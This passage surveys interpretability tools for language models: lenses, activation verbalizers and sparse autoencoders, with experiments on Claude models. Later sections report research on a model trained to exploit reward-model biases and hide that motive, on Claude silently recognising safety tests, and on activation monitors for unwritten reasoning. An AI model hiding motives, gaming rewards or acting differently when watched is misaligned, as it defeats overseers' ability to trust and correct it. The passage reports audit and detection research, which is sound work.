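Anthropic published a third kind of lens in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that token and later ones. For very small changes, the shift at token t′ is the original change multiplied by a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian. The lens uses its average:

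J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling before its output step. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the result is the logit lens.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the derivatives over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The derivatives for a single prompt reflect both a general tendency to say a word and the particular use of a concept in that prompt, and averaging is meant to leave only the general tendency. Averaging over ten prompts was already enough to beat the other two lenses.

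The Jacobian lens also benefits from including later tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, uses the example of a model reading "Michael Jordan". At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In Anthropic's tests, variants of the lens that considered only the current token did just slightly better than the logit lens.

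Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the layer that corresponds to one token. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that this is the steepest steering direction for the token, meaning that a small change along it raises the token's score more, on average across contexts, than any other change of the same size.

### Swapping an unspoken concept

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, they exchanged the activation's coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant". If V has these two directions as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the coordinates are a = V⁺h, and the edited activation is

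h′ = h + V(a_swapped − a).

Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smaller model, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. General damage to the model would rarely produce these particular wrong answers. Swapping the intermediate concepts also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This is evidence against the more serious worry that the "spider" direction might already contain some of "8", because both swaps should then work at the same depth.

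The same swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing France with China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded 76 times, and 101 times when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

The lens directions account for little of the layer's variance. Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each intermediate concept without the lens, using differences between average activations. They then split each one into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates fixed.

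### Suppressing the lens directions

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the words the model was most likely to produce next, so that the removal would damage its intermediate steps rather than its output.

Removal across the widest band reduced two-step recall almost to zero. Performance barely fell on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage, but on translation, summarising and writing sonnets it fell well below that of an undamaged Haiku 4.5. On mathematics problems, the model did much better when it wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them all internally. These results are consistent with the model using the removed directions to reason, although tasks with long or difficult answers may be more sensitive to any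 kind of damage.

A narrower experiment tested whether the model used what the lens showed. The model read eight passages, each in a language the text never named, and the team swapped that language's direction for another's. When they swapped Spanish for French, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can appear there even if the task doesn't depend on it.

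The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued text with fixed-width lines, it broke them at roughly the right place, which requires some record of their length, but the lens showed essentially no numbers. Numbers appeared only when the model was asked about the length or given a task that required it as an intermediate step.

### Comparing the three lenses

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and checked how highly each lens ranked those concepts. The tuned lens did worst, and the Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step recall and word associations but large for the rest.

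For one prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens returned meaningless fragments before about 58% of the model's depth but showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onward, without showing the intermediate steps.

That is what its training rewards, and the ranking reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, while the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. In the early layers, though, the tuned lens's advantage came from the shift b, which is the same for every input, so it was predicting likely words without using the activation.

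In two-step recall, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction given by either of the other two lenses. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions also succeeded more often.

In Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives useful intermediate concepts between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers its output is mostly noise, and in later layers it is mostly the next token. An experiment that didn't use the lens also found a change near the start of this range. The model's input was a blend of two country names. As the blend changed, activations in early layers moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about 38% of the depth onward they switched abruptly. This makes the lower boundary more credible, but it doesn't show whether the early layers lack such concepts or hold them in a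 form the lens can't read.

### Why a derivative is closer to use than a regression is

Suppose a token's activation holds only 3c, and the model later brings in s from another token and outputs s. If s and c agree for 90% of inputs, a least-squares regression from this activation to the output has a slope of 0.8/3 ≈ 0.27, because c predicts the output well. A tuned lens would learn to read c as the answer and would be right 90% of the time. But the derivative of the output with respect to this activation is zero, because changing c doesn't change the output.

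Like an intervention, a derivative measures the effect of a change rather than an association. The review adds that a regression from "basketball" to the final layer also captures concepts that the model hasn't computed yet but usually computes later when basketball comes up. An infinitesimal change is too small to trigger that later processing.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) show that the average derivative equals the regression slope if activations follow a Gaussian distribution and the later state depends only on the activation. In a transformer, the later state also depends on other tokens, and if these correlate with the activation, as s does with c above, the regression picks up their influence too. Yan and colleagues found larger approximation errors in the earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, which they suggest explain why the lens fails there. In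 *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reject the Gaussian assumption because a few entries in real activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

### Why it still falls short of proof

Averaging can hide a variable that the model uses. If the toy network's output were the product of s and c, increasing s would raise the output when c = 1 and lower it by the same amount when c = −1. The derivatives would average to zero, so the lens would show neither variable.

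Ostrow and colleagues describe this preference for consistent effects with a formula. For a direction v of unit length, the averaged Jacobian J gives a response of size

‖Jv‖ = ρ_c(v) × ρ_τ(v) × a(v).

The factor a is the average size of the response. ρ_c measures agreement between contexts, and ρ_τ measures agreement between later token positions, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the product example, ρ_c is 0. None of the factors is the variance along v, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by averaging can explain arbitrarily much or little of a layer's variance. They also warn that the averaged Jacobian needn't resemble the Jacobian for any single context.

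The lens can also show a variable that has no effect. Call the toy layer's coordinates h₁ and h₂, and let the output be

h₁ + 0.1h₂(h₂² − 9).

Since h₂ is always 3 or −3, the second term is zero for every real input, and the output is s. But the output's slope with respect to h₂ at those points is 1.8. The lens therefore gives a score of s + 5.4c, which depends mostly on c, even though flipping c doesn't change the output.

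This happens because a derivative depends on how the network would respond to activations close to the real ones, including some that never occur. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, a model's behaviour on real inputs doesn't determine the Jacobian lens's output. When they restricted the derivatives to directions in which real activations vary, the lens performed substantially worse, so this dependence matters in practice. Ordinary training constrains how a network responds to unusual activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the lens will show what the model uses.

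The evidence that Claude used "spider" therefore comes mainly from the swap. The derivative helped find a direction to test. But like other patches, the swap may create activations the model would never otherwise produce.

### Replications

The invited review is largely favourable. The reviewer replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and found the multi-step recall experiments particularly convincing. But on some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so those prompts don't rule out that the model combined related pieces of information in parallel. The reviewer had already suspected that models keep intermediate results in a shared working memory, and so needed less persuading than a sceptic would.

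The reviewer expects the lens to be useful mostly for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour. The reviewer thinks it will miss important things and produce many false positives, and that it may not help at all in a given investigation. Errors in a direction probably matter more for interventions than for reading, because an edit along an imprecise direction removes only part of the concept and disturbs something else.

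The Jacobian lens did worse in an independent test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller language model. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium version (355 million), with a near tie at the other. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 made no real difference. The Jacobian lens was also worse than the logit lens at predicting each of the next five tokens.

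The result for the next token doesn't contradict Anthropic's, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that the Jacobian lens predicted it worst. The result for later tokens counts more against the lens, because the lens averages over effects on later tokens. Still, predicting the text that follows isn't the same as finding an intermediate concept. Common tokens can also distort rankings. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries, the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but mostly by predicting filler such as commas and spaces. A fairer replication would use a task that GPT-2 can do and whose intermediate steps are known.

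### Is there a true meaning to recover?

Lenses often give different words for the same activation, and there is no set of correct answers to check them against. The developers of another method, the Geometric Lens, think the model itself can provide one. They object that other lenses depend on something outside the model, such as the text used to fit them.

The developers start with networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides its space of activations into regions with flat sides and computes a single linear function within each one. The developers divide these regions further according to which token the network would rank first in its output. They argue that an activation's true meaning is the token for its region.

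In a transformer, information from other tokens can push an activation out of its region. The Geometric Lens therefore blocks these contributions in all the remaining layers, runs the rest of the model as usual and reads the output. On the toy layer it outputs "plus" when s = 1 and "minus" when s = −1, as the logit lens does, and the output contains no information about c.

The published evidence for the Geometric Lens is thin and comes mainly from two example prompts on Phi-2, a small language model. For "The capital of France is", the lens's top-ranked token in layers 20 to 25 was "Paris" without a leading space. It then switched to the version with the space, which is correct in that position. The other prompt describes a world in which Marseille and Lyon have swapped names, then asks which city the Louvre is in. Phi-2 answered "Lyon", but the Geometric Lens, unlike the other lenses tested,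 ranked "Paris" first at a middle layer. The developers acknowledge that these patterns don't appear for every model and prompt.

Nobody knows whether Phi-2 had computed Paris as its answer at that layer, so finding "Paris" doesn't prove that the lens is right. Blocking information from other tokens may have changed the answer by preventing any further influence from the misleading city names. The mathematical argument also leaves out normalisation, and many current models use smooth functions that don't create flat-sided regions. A region's label also leaves out information that the model stores for later tokens, such as "basketball" at "Jordan".

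The lenses also measure different things:

| Lens | What it fits | What a high score for a word means |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | The output step would favour the word if it received this activation directly |
| Tuned | A matrix and shift per layer, trained to match the model's final prediction | The model tends to predict the word after activations like this one |
| Jacobian | A matrix per layer, averaged from derivatives over a set of prompts | The activation lies along directions that tend to make the word more likely, now or later |
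| Geometric | Nothing | The model would favour the word if this token received no more information from other tokens |

All four methods can be right about the same activation even when they rank different words first. An activation probably doesn't have one true meaning that a perfect lens would recover. A claim about what a word does in the computation is easier to test than a claim about the activation's true meaning.

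One way to test these methods is to use prompts with a known intermediate step, although the model might reach the answer by a shortcut. Agreement between different methods makes a shortcut less likely. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and patching experiments showed that these values affected the output at the same depths. The best way to test a claim that the model uses a concept is probably to swap that concept for another and see whether the model gives the specific answer the claim predicts.

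### One token at a time

All of these lenses are limited to the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears in the Jacobian lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that if a rare word such as "photoperiodism" appears only as "photo", the reader can't tell which word it comes from. A model may also have a single direction for twenty-two even if its vocabulary contains only separate digits. This might be one reason swapping numbers worked so poorly, though the model may instead handle small numbers outside the lens directions.

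In the Jacobian lens's output, a concept with no word of its own may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. Gurnee and colleagues describe early ways to extend the lens to phrases, but a list of phrases still wouldn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a question about a spider's legs or to a story about eight spiders. Some of the lens's token lists make no sense even in the layers where it usually works, and the team hasn't measured how often this happens. Language models that describe activations in sentences can express how concepts relate, but they take more compute to run and may add details that aren't in the activation.

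## Case studies of language models that describe activations

A verbalizer is a language model that, unlike a lens, describes activations in sentences. It receives an activation, usually another model's, in place of one token of its prompt and then generates text about it as usual. Some verbalizers need no training. Others are trained to answer questions with known answers, or to write descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation.

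### Placing an activation in a new prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced the simplest method, Patchscopes, in 2024. A researcher runs a model on some text, records the activation h at one layer and token, and gives the model a second prompt. In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the second prompt lists items, each repeated after an arrow ("cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello"), and ends with a question mark. The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with h. Since each item in the prompt is repeated, the model's next word should name whatever h represents.

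Other prompts require more than a name. If h comes from "United Kingdom" and the prompt requires the largest city, the model may answer "London". But h may have contained only "United Kingdom", and the layers that processed the new prompt may have supplied the city.

Patchscopes also inserts activations where they would not normally occur in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that this can distort the description or make it omit important content.

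### Training on questions with known answers

LatentQA, by Pan and colleagues, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about the target model's activations. The researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to show a little triumphant hubris in its next reply, and record its activations. Another language model writes a question about how the assistant will respond, along with the correct answer. The verbalizer receives the activations and the question, but not the instruction, and learns to give that answer. The trained verbalizer is in effect a supervised probe whose labels are sentences and whose target property changes with each question.

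*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) used a wider mix of training tasks. Its oracles learn to answer LatentQA's questions, as well as yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment. In a third task, the oracle receives an activation and has to write the text that came before or after it. This task is easy to scale up because it needs no labels. It also teaches oracles to recover nearby text well, which makes their answers hard to evaluate.

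### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Training on questions works only where researchers already know something about what an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, trains two copies of the target model together. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced h, turns z back into an activation, R(z). Training minimises the loss

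L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations, each scaled to length 1, and over the descriptions that the verbalizer samples for them. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Gradients don't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to better reconstructions.

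The loss does not require the text to be readable, and in early experiments without a warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. The team therefore first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read a passage up to some token and listed the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what came next. The verbalizer learned to produce this list from the activation at that token, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. This warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

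The lists are one model's guesses about another model's processing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases. Chalnev independently arrived at much the same design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, also because no dataset pairs activations with correct descriptions.

A higher FVE could also come from a private code between the two copies. If so, rewording a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. On tests with known answers, the descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

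Like CKA, the loss favours high-variance features. In the toy layer (s, 3c), a description that gives only c has an FVE of 0.9, while one that gives only s, the variable the model uses, has an FVE of 0.1. An FVE of 0.8 still leaves a fifth of the variance undescribed, and that fifth may contain the part that determines an answer.

### Editing a planned rhyme

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model tends to complete with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference Δ between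 the results. They then changed the activation at the line break to

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the edit. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The team reports that steering worked only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and fewer than 80% ended in either of the two words. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it did work on the older Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

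The edit might make "mouse" more likely even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting direction at one token of the formula. Odd answers became much more common, and a random direction had less effect. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, because the edit changed the reward rather than the answer. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

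### Replies in the wrong language

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who had mentioned vodka. Descriptions of the activations referred to Russian well before the model began its reply, even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The model still replied in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

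The pattern held in five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would eventually use and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The team suspected faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

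This is one of the strongest results for verbalizers because the descriptions led to a prediction that the team could check outside the network. It is also hard to see how anyone would have thought to ask an activation oracle the right question or train a probe for the right property. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the target model, so it may have learned the same tendency to guess at a user's native language. The descriptions could therefore reflect the verbalizer's own guesses as well as the activations, though they would still have led the team to the faulty data.

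### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

A more systematic test used a version of Haiku 3.5 in which researchers had planted a motive. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, have 52 biases, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that fact. An automated auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover the motive behind the model's odd behaviour.

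According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and without access to the training data. Without the autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

The autoencoder added nothing when the auditor could search the original pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because searching alone worked well. The autoencoder also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that the auditor found. The team had extended an earlier grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals. This was reasonable but probably helped the autoencoder's score.

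The verbalizer was also a copy of the altered model here, so it had already learned from the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the autoencoder drew out this latent knowledge. Whether the motive comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's weights hardly matters to an auditor, since both are evidence about the model, but it does matter for a claim about what a layer represents. Autoencoders for a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, which would be surprising if the verbalizer were relying on memory alone and so suggests that the activations contributed something.

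### Suspicions that the model doesn't mention

Anthropic has also used the descriptions to estimate how often Claude recognises a safety test without mentioning it. The team took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the conversation if any of their descriptions referred to an evaluation. By this measure, Opus 4.6 recognised the test in 16% of conversations in an evaluation of destructive coding, although it never wrote this down. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary use of Claude.

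Nobody can check these figures directly, so the team checked whether they moved in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic lowered the figures or left them unchanged. This is weak evidence, because a verbalizer would give the same result if it only recovered the prompt text and inferred from it that the model was being tested. Steering provides better evidence. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the figures on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered them, including on evaluations where the model never mentioned a test.

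The percentages are mainly useful for comparisons. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own writing did, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely included the relevant passage.

### Fluent and false

Descriptions often contain wrong details. For the couplet, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was not in the prompt. Researchers call such inventions confabulations.

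Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a verbalizer, a language model that describes activations, by checking its claims about the input text, which are easy to verify. Claims about a general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention.

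The training objective may explain why such errors survive. The name of a Korean chronicle probably moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, which is roughly the right topic, so the loss does little to discourage it. Consistent with this, deleting a false but related claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. Deleting a true claim did the most harm on average, but the differences were too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

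Repetition was a more useful sign, as claims that also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens were more likely to be true. All of these checks concern the input text. A false claim about the model's reasoning is more serious, because there is no text to compare it with.

### Answering from the input text

Even a true description may reveal only what the model has just read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* with questions from evaluations of earlier verbalizers. For example, the target model reads a text about the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the activations.

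Li and colleagues compared the verbalizers with an ordinary copy of the same model, which received the text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Input besides the question | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One token's activation | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA | The activations of all tokens at one layer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
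| Ordinary model | The original text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The activations gave no advantage over the text. Patchscopes did worst, even though the researchers inserted the activation at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a success if any of the resulting answers was right. When they used a single layer, Patchscopes' accuracy on Llama was only about 0.1.

Li and colleagues then checked whether a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations at layer 15, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. The copy's average accuracy was again 0.64, the same as LatentQA's. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover it and answer from general knowledge.

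These results don't prove that LatentQA works this way, because a verbalizer that did read the target model's knowledge could get the same score. But they do show that these questions can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Whose knowledge is it?

To separate the explanations, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and hobbies, and trained the target model on their biographies. No ordinary language model could know these facts, so a verbalizer could answer only by reading them from the activations. They later trained the verbalizer on such facts as well, and finally tested a verbalizer that had learned the facts on a target that hadn't. These are average accuracies over six attributes:

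| Target trained on the facts | Verbalizer trained on the facts | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The last row is the most damaging because the verbalizers did about as well when the target model had never learned the facts as when it had. In the second row, then, they were probably drawing on their own training. In another version of the experiment, Li and colleagues shuffled the attributes of more realistic people before training the target model. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

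The zeros in the first row are less conclusive because they come from a version with more possible answers, where lucky guesses are rarer. In the later version, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the facts may have been hard to decode from those activations by any method. The study also covers only 8-billion-parameter models and two methods, and it predates natural language autoencoders. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all of their own tests of informativeness, so those tests leave the same question open.

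### Activation oracles on harder questions

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tried publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models on tasks unlike those in their training. Many answers were too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the answers were confident but made up. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a blog post on the same problems, gives the example of a puzzle about arranging plates. The oracle's answer correctly referred to arrangements but then discussed the letters of the word "BANANA", which were unrelated to the puzzle.

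Jakkli and colleagues attribute many apparent successes to *text inversion*, in which the oracle paraphrases the text around an activation. The oracle is heavily trained for this, since about 600,000 of its training examples involve identifying nearby words. If a model has just written about modular arithmetic and the oracle describes the model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may have recovered only the topic, and someone who read the text could have made the same guess.

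Another difficulty is that the question itself suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. An autoencoder is given no question, so if its description mentions Russian, that is stronger evidence that the model thinks the user is Russian than an oracle's "yes" when asked directly.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* changed the training data by using text that the target model had written and avoiding questions that an oracle could answer by text inversion. These changes led to modest but statistically significant reductions in vagueness and confabulation.

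An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present in an activation. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes oracles that were fine-tuned on a concept and could then no longer name it in activations, even though an ordinary oracle could still name it from the same activations. A linear classifier could decode the concept inside the failing oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's later layers restored its ability to name the concept. The failing oracles' wrong answers were usually confident. A concept's absence from a description is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

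### A probe that can write

As with a large probe, it can be unclear whether a verbalizer or the network computed the information that the verbalizer reports, and the problem is more severe with verbalizers. Even a probe with a single hidden layer could memorise most of Hewitt and Liang's random tags, whereas a verbalizer has billions of parameters and has learned a great deal about the world before it receives its first activation. Given the toy activation, it could compute the product of s and c and report it in a clear sentence, even though the network never computes the product.

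Invented biographies serve roughly the same purpose for verbalizers as random labels do for probes, since both involve facts that the verbalizer or probe can't have learned elsewhere. But this control tests a verbalizer only on the invented facts. A probe is tested on held-out examples for the same property it will later be used to detect, while a verbalizer may make a claim of a kind that nobody has tested. A linear probe is also less able to produce unsupported claims, because it can only compute a weighted sum of the activation's entries as a score for a chosen property.

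That restriction is also why a probe would not have found the faulty translations. A verbalizer is better at suggesting hypotheses, which a probe or an intervention is better at testing. In one case, Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 and gave the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis that traced the influence of learned features on the answer supported this.

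### What Anthropic trusts verbalizers with

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team now sees these tools. The team had spent years trying to break models down completely into understandable parts, which proved difficult. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Turning activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

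One reason to use language models that describe activations, even if they make mistakes, is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads activations could catch some of what the written reasoning leaves out.

The computation required limits how widely Anthropic can use the autoencoders in their original form. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. For individual investigations, they advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across tokens, and confirming important findings with an independent method.

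## Benchmarks of unsupervised features against supervised probes

A verbalizer writes a new description for each activation. An older way to look for unanticipated properties is to learn one fixed set of features from many activations and name them afterward. If those features match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should do about as well as a probe trained on the raw activations, and perhaps better on unfamiliar data. Several teams have tested this since 2025, and the probes have usually performed better.

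### From clusters to sparse features

The simplest approach is clustering. In 2022, Dalvi and colleagues recorded BERT's activations for words in context, repeatedly merged the closest clusters, and asked people to name the resulting clusters. Unlike DirectProbe, this method forms clusters without labels. Many clusters didn't fit standard linguistic categories. Some combined grammar with meaning, and others contained words for animals or demographic groups.

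Clustering puts each activation in one group, although a word can be a verb, in the past tense and part of a complaint at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows several features to be active together. It relies on the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and using only a few at a time.

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

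z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, with one entry per feature. The function σ replaces negative entries with zero, so most features are inactive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

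usually with each direction held to length 1. The first term measures reconstruction error, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. JumpReLU SAEs instead penalise the number of active features and set any activity below a learned threshold to zero. TopK SAEs simply keep the k largest entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on 500 million tokens for the language model Gemma-2-2B, which is 32 times as many features as the activations have dimensions.

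This loss does not refer to the variables the model uses. An SAE with four features could rebuild the toy layer (s, 3c) with one feature for each value of s and one for each value of c. Two features would then be active for every input, with strengths of 1 and 3. It could also use one feature for each corner of the rectangle. Only one feature would then be active for every input, with a strength of √10 ≈ 3.2. Both solutions rebuild the layer exactly, but the second is sparser by either measure, so training would favour it even though it has no feature for s. The best single feature would then classify s correctly at only three of the four corners.

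Unsupervised features have no labels at first. To label one, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most, along with some that activate it weakly or not at all, and ask a language model what the activating texts have in common. To check the label, they have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, then score the label by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

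Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2025 report that averaging these scores over all features can be misleading. Most of an SAE's features could represent particular pairs of words, which are easy to label, while a few features that nobody can interpret account for nearly all the reconstruction. They recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to features that are active more often.

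### Classification with difficult data

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. They expected features that match human concepts to help most when the training data was poor. Their main experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

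For each task, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe was a logistic regression trained on only the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and small neural networks.

With so many SAEs available, one of them will often beat the probes on a given test set by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined two researchers, only one of whom has SAE probes, who each choose the method with the best validation score. Under ordinary conditions, the first researcher would choose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average than the second. The results were no better under harder conditions:

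| Difficulty | How the team created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from having SAE probes |
| Unequal classes | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain from having SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped at random | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
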